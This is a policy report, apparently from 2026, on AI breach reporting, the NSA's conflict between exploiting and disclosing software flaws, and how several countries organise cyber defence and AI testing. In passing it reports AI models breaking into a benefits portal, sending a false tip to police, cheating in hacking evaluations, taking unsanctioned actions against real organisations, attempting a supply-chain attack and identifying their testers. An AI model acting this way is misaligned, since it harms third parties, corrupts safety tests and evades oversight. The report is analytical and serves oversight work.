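Suppose that in 2026 the law had required AI companies to tell both the victim and one government contact within 72 hours of having good reason to think that a model had broken into a system. OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by about 15 August instead of 10 September. The portal could have been offline almost four weeks earlier, even if officials had been just as slow to read the email. Philadelphia would have heard about the false tip six days sooner, which would have made no practical difference. Anthropic sent its July notices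 three days after the discovery, so they would have met the deadline or come very close. The rule wouldn't have made OpenAI discover the Hugging Face break-in any sooner.

Australia would have benefited only if the American rule covered foreign victims, and an American law might well require a report to Washington but not to the server's owners. Australia could pass its own law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He also said that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

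A reporting mandate could have bad side effects. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review covering "billions" of test and training runs, and reviews on that scale will turn up many trivial events, such as a model filling in a newsletter form. If companies had to report them all, CISA, which is already short of staff, would take longer to get to the serious ones. A duty that starts when a company discovers an incident also discourages companies from looking hard. Anthropic's search of its own records would have created many legal obligations that a less diligent competitor would have avoided.

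Lawmakers could reduce both problems. They could limit the reporting duty to cases where a model got past a security control or impersonated a person to a public body, which would cover the portal and the murder tip but not the newsletter. They could also require companies to log every test that reaches the internet and search those logs within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. If OpenAI had found the breach within 30 days and reported it within three more, Services Australia would have heard by 21 July, rather than in mid-August under the 72-hour rule alone.

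Companies would find a mandate easier to accept if they could send one report to one office. The 2022 law already lets companies skip a report to CISA if they have reported to another federal agency that has an agreement to share the report with CISA. Voluntary reporting would still matter for everything that isn't an incident, such as a suspicious job applicant or 40 accounts asking about infusion pumps, because no legal definition could cover every odd thing a company might notice.

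## Can an agency that exploits weaknesses also be trusted to fix them?

A company that reports a software flaw to the NSA can't be sure whether the agency will help repair it or use it to break into someone else's computers. The agency's dual mission is to exploit weaknesses in foreign systems and protect American ones. The two jobs conflict when foreign and American systems use the same product.

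Suppose NSA hackers find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the product's maker, in a popular office router. A foreign defence ministry uses the router, and so do 3,000 American clinics. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can read the ministry's traffic, perhaps for years, but any criminal who finds the same flaw can get into the clinics. If it tells the maker, everyone gets the repair, including the ministry.

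The conflict between exploiting weaknesses and fixing them mattered less in the Cold War, when Soviet forces mostly used Soviet cipher machines and the NSA could break them without putting Americans at risk. Now most governments run much the same software. The NSA does too, as the PHP flaws behind November's NSANet outage showed.

### One agency or two

The best argument for keeping offense and defense in one agency is that both involve finding flaws, so the NSA's practice at breaking into systems also helps it protect them. Its eavesdroppers may learn that foreign hackers have found a hole in a mail server, and their defensive colleagues can call the maker that afternoon. Defenders in another agency would probably get a shorter report later. A split wouldn't stop the NSA's hackers from keeping flaws secret, and it would leave nobody inside the agency whose job was to argue for fixing them.

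The argument against trusting such an agency starts with incentives. A good intercept can reach the president the next morning, and everyone knows which agency supplied it. If a gang uses a router flaw to shut down a clinic, the public may never learn that the NSA knew about the flaw. Even an honest official will tend to give too much weight to the intercept because its benefits are easier to see.

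Trust is a separate problem, because even good advice is less useful if people suspect the adviser. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM with an encryption method that became a federal standard. It persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the method easier to break by brute force, and critics suspected that it had also sabotaged the method's internal tables. Around 1990, academics discovered a way of attacking such methods and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM and the NSA had already known about the attack and kept it secret. The agency had helped to strengthen the standard in one way and weaken it in another, and outsiders took more than a decade to work that out.

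### From Reagan's directive to the Computer Security Act

President Ronald Reagan extended the NSA's reach into civilian government with a directive known as NSDD-145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). He made the NSA director "national manager" for the security of government communications and computers, with power to approve all security standards, techniques and equipment. The policy covered classified systems and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. Officials were to encourage private companies to protect such information and help them where appropriate. The civilian standards office, then called the National Bureau of Standards, needed approval from a steering group of senior officials to issue computer security standards.

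Reagan did set limits, such as barring the national manager from inspecting another department's facilities without permission from that department's head. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's auditors at GAO initially called the directive a positive step.

Their doubts grew as officials broadened what counted as "sensitive" information. A policy issued in October 1986 included financial, industrial and agricultural information, among much else, and personal details that citizens had given the government. In *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, Socolar (1987), testifying for the auditors, called the resulting military influence over civilian information "worrisome". He also thought the NSA's expertise was valuable, and said the standards bureau would need much more capability to take over the job.

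Congress sided with him. Under the U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), the bureau, which became NIST later in 1988, writes the security standards for civilian federal computers. It must draw on the NSA's guidelines, but only to the extent that it judges them suitable for civilian systems. The act also guaranteed the NSA a seat on a 13-member advisory board. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush issued a new directive, NSD-42, which limited the national manager's role to national security systems, and that limit remains in place.

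In June 2026 Trump reversed the 1987 arrangement for one question, the hacking ability of AI models, on which NIST now only advises.

### A standard with a possible back door

The 1987 law gave NIST the responsibility, but the NSA still had far more cryptographers. The danger of this imbalance became clear with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST included in a standard in 2006.

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers make those keys from random numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG produced them with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be multiplied by whole numbers, which is easy to do and practically impossible to undo. The generator holds a secret number, *s*, and repeats two steps:

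1. It multiplies Q by *s* and releases most of the digits of the answer's horizontal coordinate as its "random" output.
2. It multiplies P by *s* and uses the horizontal coordinate of that answer as its next secret number.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q. They see one output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits until they have *s* × Q. Then they multiply it by *d*:

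*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

That gives them the generator's next secret number, so they can predict everything it produces from then on, including other people's keys.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had *d*, but NIST's standard didn't explain where Q had come from. Companies kept using the generator. According to Threatpost, it was in RSA's BSAFE, a software library that many commercial products relied on.

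According to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), journalists reported in September 2013 on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, in which the NSA claimed that it "became the sole editor" of the standard. The standard's history made this claim easier to believe. Kelsey's NIST presentation, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, traces the project to a banking standards group in about 1998. The group's drafts weren't public, so academics could hardly comment on them, and the project ended up mainly in the hands of NIST and NSA employees.

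NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it from the draft standard in April 2014. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" as reasons. After the review, the standard kept its other three generators, which NIST (2015) still considered secure.

Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had *d* or used it. The agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that it should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as outsiders found the possible trapdoor, which was a fairly modest admission. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two new NSA ciphers that may have been sound, partly because several delegations remembered the episode and didn't trust the agency.

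### Splitting the agency, then merging it

In December 2013, a review group that Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks advised him to separate the NSA from Cyber Command and to move the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a new agency elsewhere in the defence department. It also said that the government shouldn't undermine encryption standards and should normally get previously unknown flaws repaired, keeping one secret only briefly and for important intelligence.

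Obama left the NSA's defensive arm inside the agency. In 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged it with the arm that collected signals intelligence, the opposite of what the group had advised. He thought people who attacked and defended the same kinds of network should work together. After the merger, a software company that wanted the NSA's help had to deal with a directorate that also broke into software.

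General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, partly undid this in 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head. In January 2020 the directorate told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checked digital certificates, and took public credit for finding it, which the agency had rarely done before. The disclosure was useful, but the NSA chose which flaw to announce, and the public can't compare it with the ones the agency kept secret.

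### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The NSA isn't supposed to decide alone whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for its own use. Since 2010 the government has had a vulnerabilities equities process, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The current rules, in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favour telling the maker unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

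In the router example, the process would go like this:

1. The NSA sends a description of the flaw to the process's secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The secretariat is itself part of the NSA.
2. Within one working day, the secretariat tells the other agencies. They include the CIA, Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce.
3. The agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest. Homeland Security might object that clinics use the router, and the CIA might be using the flaw already.
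4. Specialists argue it out. If the agencies can't agree, their representatives on a review board vote, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the NSA normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it looks again each year, or within one working day of learning that criminals or another country are using it.

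Some flaws skip the review. The board doesn't vote on a flaw that the government buys from a dealer under a nondisclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. This exemption gives an agency a reason to buy flaws under nondisclosure agreements.

Rob Joyce, who ran the process from the White House in 2017 and had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit, argued that keeping some flaws secret let the government watch "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape notice, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). He had a point, because a foreign intelligence service that patches its computers promptly is hard to watch any other way.

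Officials have long claimed that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review to the makers. The only published count, in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, isn't enough to check that claim because it omits how many flaws the review board kept secret. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that had come up in earlier years and that the board had presumably kept secret at least once. ODNI couldn't report how many of the 39 anyone had repaired because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

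Even an accurate 90 percent disclosure rate could mislead, because it counts a flaw in an obscure printer driver the same as one in every copy of Windows. An agency would try harder to keep the Windows flaw secret.

### EternalBlue

The best-known example of this conflict is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Officials had discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the intelligence the tool produced was too valuable to give up.

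The NSA then lost the tool, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. The agency had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft had released a patch in March. In May, hackers whom the American government later linked to North Korea used the flaw to spread WannaCry, which locked up more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed in June, and the White House put its damage at about $10 billion.

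The process probably did little here, because it hardly existed when the NSA started using the flaw. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 the NSA alone reviewed the flaws it found, without bringing them to the other agencies. The public doesn't know whether the board ever discussed EternalBlue after that. EternalBlue should have been an easy case for annual review, because almost every office in the world ran Windows.

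As with EternalBlue, a flaw can do harm without anyone else rediscovering it if someone steals the finished tool. This is awkward for people who defend keeping flaws secret, because they usually argue that a well-chosen flaw is hard for others to find.

WannaCry also shows that disclosing a flaw does not guarantee protection. Most victims had not installed Microsoft's patch, which had been available for two months. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, they would have had five years to install a patch, and many would have replaced their computers by then.

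The Trump administration published the 2017 rules six months after the WannaCry attack. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes them as a response to demands for openness that followed the Shadow Brokers leaks.

### When AI finds the flaws

The equities process rests on the assumption that serious flaws are hard to find. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of unknown ones in testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In August, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that the security firm Mandiant had used AI agents to find more than 100 critical flaws in two days during a single investigation.

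The June executive order could bring such discoveries to the NSA in two ways. One is the government's early access to covered models. If NSA staff spent those 30 days searching common software for flaws, they would have a head start on the trusted partners who are supposed to repair it. That might not matter much, since the partners would soon run the same model on the same software. The order also lets a company negotiate limits on the government's "use" of its model, so a developer could insist that officials only test it. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has done so, because the framework is secret.

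The other way is the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and it passes flaws to software makers through a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Using a university platform was sensible because software makers may respond more readily to Carnegie Mellon than to the NSA. But a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would also be very useful to hackers, and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps run the clearinghouse. In the order, Trump neither mentioned the equities process nor forbade the intelligence agencies to use what companies submit. The NSA may not intend to use it, but a cautious company could still keep its findings to itself.

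Experts doubted the clearinghouse for more practical reasons. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), they said the government's promises were overblown, though the clearinghouse might help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Johnson noted that nobody had explained how it would work with NIST's existing database of flaws.

The PHP flaws are an example of the good outcome. OpenAI and others found them with AI and reported them privately in August, and PHP's maintainers spent two months fixing them. *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, says Amazon caught someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public. Either the secret leaked or someone else found the same flaws. If the NSA had found them in August and kept them secret, it might have had them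 to itself for only a few weeks.

### From 40 flaws to 4,000

To see where the process would break, suppose the board considers 40 flaws a year, roughly what the 2023 figure suggests, and AI raises that to 4,000. Suppose also that ten agencies each spend four hours on every flaw, that a quarter of the cases are contested, and that each contested case takes the board two hours. Finally, suppose the board meets for six hours a month, or 72 hours a year, and decides to keep one flaw in ten.

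| | 40 flaws a year | 4,000 flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff time | 1,600 hours (about one full-time job) | 160,000 hours (about 100 jobs) |
| Contested cases | 10 | 1,000 |
| Board time needed, with 72 hours available | 20 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Flaws kept | 4 | 400 |
| Kept flaws that others find within a year, at 6 percent | One every four years or so | 24 |
| The same, at 30 percent | About 1 | 120 |

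The 6 percent is close to what RAND researchers estimated in 2017 for one collection of zero-days. The 30 percent is a guess at what might happen when criminals have capable models too.

The government could hire 100 people, but it couldn't easily find another 1,928 hours a year for senior officials from ten agencies to meet. Without them, at two hours a case, the officials would need almost 28 years to get through one year's disputes. The undecided flaws would stay secret in the meantime, so a backlog has the same effect as a decision to keep them all secret, but nobody has to defend it.

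The table also leaves out the yearly reviews. By the second year the board would have to look again at hundreds of flaws it had already kept.

The board would cope better if every flaw went to the maker after five working days unless an agency objected, and if all the agencies together could object only 30 times a year. The board would then need 60 hours, which it has. It would keep at most 30 flaws, and others would find about two of them within a year, or nine at the higher rate. Intelligence officials would say, reasonably, that nobody knows in January which 30 flaws they will want in November. They could partly solve this by giving up an old flaw whenever they wanted to keep a new one.

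The makers would then have about 3,970 flaws to repair, and many couldn't keep up. In June a security-firm author claimed in Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026) that fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were fully patched. His firm's business is finding flaws, so he has an interest in making the problem look urgent, but even if his figure is only roughly right, very few had been fully patched. Sending 200 reports in one morning to a volunteer who maintains a free program doesn't protect anyone. The government would have to report the worst flaws first, ideally with a tested repair for each.

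### Proposals for a new process

Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming wave of AI-found flaws requires changes to the process. Both know it well. Daniel was the White House adviser when the process began to work properly, and Jason Healey of Columbia University later worked at CISA. Rapid7, a security company, also wants the process updated, more investment in the public databases of flaws, and standard disclosures from AI companies about what their models can do. An article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and calls for a coordinated national and international effort that would include software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency services.

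Whether the NSA should keep fewer software flaws secret depends partly on how many there are. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether flaws were sparse or dense. Reporting a flaw makes users noticeably safer if a program has only ten, but changes little if it has ten thousand, since attackers will use another. AI should help answer this question, because makers can now use it to search their own products much more thoroughly. Abundant flaws also make each one less valuable to the NSA, which could report one and soon find another. This weakens the argument for secrecy when flaws are dense, at least for an agency with a good AI model.

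Putting the process into law would matter more than adjusting its deadlines. Congress has legislated only the duty to report on it, so a president can change the rest just by notifying the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration switching the default from disclosing vulnerabilities to keeping them. In 2017, senators proposed the PATCH Act, which would have made the board permanent and Homeland Security its chair, but it never passed. That change looks more attractive now, though CISA would need enough staff.

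The clearinghouse needs a simpler fix. Trump could order that flaws sent to Gold Eagle go only to people who will repair them or defend against them. The 2015 information-sharing law is a precedent, since it limits what agencies may do with the attack details that companies give them. The NSA would lose little, because it can run its own models.

None of these proposals gives the government control over flaws that a company finds first. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* notes that who decides on disclosure becomes a fraught question when a private company controls the model. Suppose the board votes to keep the router flaw secret, and a few days later Anthropic's model finds it. Anthropic will probably tell the router's maker. The NSA could ask Anthropic to wait, but that would reveal that the agency already knew about the flaw and was using it.

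## How do other countries divide the work?

In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the agency that advises hospitals and other organizations on cybersecurity is part of the intelligence service that hacks foreign governments. The United States is the exception among the Five Eyes, because CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. An American company that finds a software flaw can report it to CISA instead of the NSA, but a British company has no such choice because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

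Germany and France keep their public cyber agencies apart from their foreign intelligence services. In China, party and state security bodies share the work, with few barriers between them. These arrangements are older than today's AI models, and most governments have added an AI body to their existing structure.

| | Public cyber agency | Where it sits | Who tests advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
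| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ | AI Security Institute, in the science department |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department |
| Germany | BSI | Interior ministry | BSI, mainly for security flaws |
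| France | ANSSI | Prime minister's security secretariat | INESIA, a network of existing bodies |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China, with two security ministries | Communist Party and central government | The Cyberspace Administration, mainly for banned content |
| European Union | ENISA (advice only) | EU agency | AI Office, in the European Commission |

### Cyber defence inside the intelligence service

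Britain created the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 by merging GCHQ's defensive arm with several smaller government teams. Before then, a bank with intruders in its network might not have known which team to call. Ministers put the centre inside GCHQ so that its staff could use secret intelligence and learn from colleagues who break into networks. They also gave it a London office and a mostly public role. It can't fine private firms or give them orders, which probably makes firms more willing to call it.

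GCHQ has the same dual mission as the NSA, so it also has to decide which software flaws to disclose. Under the process GCHQ published in 2018, the default is to disclose, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that decides the hardest cases. So the person responsible for defending British networks makes the final decision, while Homeland Security has one vote among many in the American process. But the chief executive is also a senior GCHQ official, and other departments join the discussion only when the case seems to need them.

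Canada followed in 2018, when it put its Cyber Centre inside the Communications Security Establishment. A 2019 law sets separate rules for the agency's foreign intelligence, cyber defence and attacks on foreign networks. The law lets the agency work on a private company's network if the company asks in writing, the government has designated the network as important, and the defence minister authorises the work. An AI developer could use this help after a theft if ministers had already designated its systems.

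The Australian Signals Directorate handles eavesdropping, cyberattack and cyber defence, and has been an independent agency in the defence portfolio since 2018. It contacted OpenAI's staff after the Medicare breach. Since 2024, Australian law has limited what other agencies can do with information that a company volunteers to the directorate about a cyber incident. A regulator generally can't use it to build a case against the company, which would reassure a lawyer worried about who will read a frank report. The regulator can still gather the same facts with its own powers.

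### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain gave the testing of AI models to the AI Security Institute rather than to GCHQ. It set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. When the name changed, the institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the government said the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise, Startups Magazine reported.

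Some of the AI Security Institute's expertise came with its staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Adam Beaumont, then the interim director, as a former top AI officer at GCHQ. Hiring such officials brings in their judgement about foreign hackers while leaving decisions about what to publish with a civilian department. The NCSC and defence science agencies also "work closely" with the institute, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025).

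The AI Security Institute relies on AI companies' goodwill. It reported that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards in 2025 so that it could look for ways around them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting good technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay. But they point out that it can't compel a company to share anything, and they think its early access to models has been under threat.

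The US government may now also have a say in the institute's access to models. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Two years earlier, a developer could simply send the institute a model. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, a careful developer would probably ask American officials first.

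The 2026 Budget gave the institute an extra £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. It also included £70 million for a centre at the NCSC to find and reduce weaknesses in the country's networks, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue.

That last unit could blur a fairly clear division of labour. Two weeks before the Budget, the government had asked the NCSC and the institute to work out how to respond to such incidents. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the NCSC would know how to get it out, and the institute would know why models do strange things. The unit will need people with both skills and will most likely recruit them from the other two bodies.

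### How the British bodies worked together in one week

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, announced on 27 November 2026 that its online services were disrupted, and later confirmed a cyber attack. The National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre helped the department investigate. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that attackers appeared to have used AI tools, but the government hadn't identified the tools or finished its forensic work, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

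On 29 November the institute wrote Burnham a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. That day he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was near a "dangerous tipping point" because systems might soon build better versions of themselves without human control. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he relied on the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February in under five. On 1 December the institute published its newest hacking test, and the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

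Officials acted impressively fast, taking a test result to the prime minister and telling the public within days, with practical advice. The timing also suited Burnham, who wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A tester whose results support a prime minister's campaign has to be careful to publish results that don't support it just as quickly.

Britain also has too many leads. Security minister Dan Jarvis is to run a cross-government programme on cyber defence, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, and the prime minister has an AI taskforce. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI at the end of November and will chair it. He has less time for it than Jay Clayton has for the Super Intelligence Force, but he doesn't run any of the agencies that will be arguing.

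### The published hacking tests

The institute tests hacking ability partly on practice networks called "cyber ranges". The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on this network ten times. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in three of the attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps overall. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

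Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. The institute warned against reading much into the failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part. A month later, a newer version finished both ranges, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

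| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
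| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, chance alone would have given the newer version of Mythos Preview a lead of at least three on The Last Ones nearly one time in five, even if the two versions had been equally good. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

If failure has no consequences, an attacker with a three in ten chance of success per attempt will also get in at least once in seven tries about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁷). In practice, failure often does have consequences, because a defender may notice the first clumsy attempt. The Last Ones had no defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

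In the UK, the AI Security Institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) when it built Zero Energy, a simulated network designed to be harder to solve. The network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way through, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models solved it in every completed run, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

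The institute set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended, although they had no passwords. The models therefore started roughly where an attacker would be after getting into the network. The institute disclosed the mistake and plans to test both starting points next time.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that a model could evade a good security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, a judgement that a laboratory can't easily make by itself. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old systems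 they can't repair.

### What the openness shows

The British experience suggests American officials could publish much more about how they test models. The institute has named the models, published step counts and prices, and admitted its own error. The NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped design the harder networks and publicised the results, so GCHQ evidently didn't think publication would help Britain's enemies much.

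Publishing test results lets outsiders dispute them. Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used public evidence to examine the question. Outsiders cannot do the same when the NSA director assesses a model in secret.

Tests also quickly stop separating the best models from one another, and outsiders need to know when that happens. The institute had expected Zero Energy to last for months, but the models beat it as soon as they tried it, chief executive Henry de Zoete told reporters, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The public now knows that this network can't separate the best models, but has no way of knowing whether the same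 is true of the classified American test that officials finished in August.

The AI Security Institute has also been open about embarrassing problems in its testing. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. According to its blog, it later disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and in October it published an analysis of why one of them, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack.

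This incident is also the best argument against leaving dangerous tests to a civilian body. An agency that handles hostile software every day might have contained the AI agents. The institute had a warning in April, when an agent in an isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the operators. By October the institute had tightened its security and said that more work remained. But OpenAI and Anthropic had the same kind of failure this year, and the NSA's record is unknown.

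The published tests are only part of the institute's work. According to the government's factsheet, it also shares findings with "national security partners", and outsiders can't tell how many results only those partners see. A developer that disliked a harsh report could refuse the next request for access. The institute's results for closed models would then cover only companies willing to take part.

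Britain's institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July it published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. American officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing a month earlier, so at least one of CAISI's assessments still reached the public through Britain. The institute has also estimated that recent open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The narrower gap matters for the American framework because it doesn't cover open models.

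### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

GCHQ has a more direct role in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced at a NATO cyber conference on 25 November 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*, the partners are GCHQ, the NCSC, the foreign and science departments, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, an innovation company. The government gave LASR £8.22 million and invited businesses to add more, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024) reported.

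LASR's mission is to reduce risks "to and from AI", according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. That covers both protecting AI systems and protecting people from them, which is very close to the AI Security Institute's remit. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a trade press report on the launch, points out this overlap. The AI Security Institute was also one of LASR's contributors.

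In practice, the institute mostly tests other people's models, while LASR pays for research and tries to turn it into products. Through LASR, a mathematician at Oxford can work on hidden weaknesses in AI models without joining an intelligence agency, and GCHQ learns what she finds. The government also wanted LASR to work with allies, starting with the Five Eyes, according to UKAuthority's *Government sets up laboratory for AI security research*. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined LASR's discussion with international partners at the RSA Conference, a big security industry event. But LASR is a small part of the British effort. Its £8.22 million is about a fifteenth of what the institute received in one Budget.

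### Germany and France keep them apart

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, grew out of the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service. A law moved that work to a new civilian agency under the interior ministry in 1991. President Obama's review group recommended roughly the same change for the NSA in 2013.

The BSI now protects federal networks, certifies products and advises businesses, and it has published criteria for checking the security of AI services. It is not fully separate from spying, because the interior ministry that oversees it also oversees the federal police, the domestic intelligence service and an office that develops surveillance tools for them. A German company that reports a flaw in a phone can be fairly sure that foreign intelligence officers won't read the report first, but the minister responsible for the BSI also wants the police to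 be able to get into phones. Critics have long asked for the BSI to be more independent of the ministry.

France avoided that conflict. Its cyber agency, ANSSI, has reported since 2009 to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, an office that coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The foreign intelligence service and the armed forces carry out hacking operations. French strategy documents justify this separation on the grounds that it makes companies and ministries more willing to let ANSSI's staff into their networks. The agencies still meet in a joint centre during serious attacks, because the people who repair the network need to know who is attacking it.

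ANSSI is much more powerful than CISA or the NCSC. It sets rules for operators of vital services such as electricity and water, who must report serious incidents to it. Since 2023, French law has also required software makers to tell it about significant flaws in their products. Such a requirement is easier to accept when the agency that receives the reports doesn't break into computers.

France created INESIA for AI in January 2025. It has no legal status of its own and links ANSSI with the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a group of government data specialists. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly. Linking existing bodies saves money and avoids creating a rival to them, but a developer with a problem still has to find out which member to contact.

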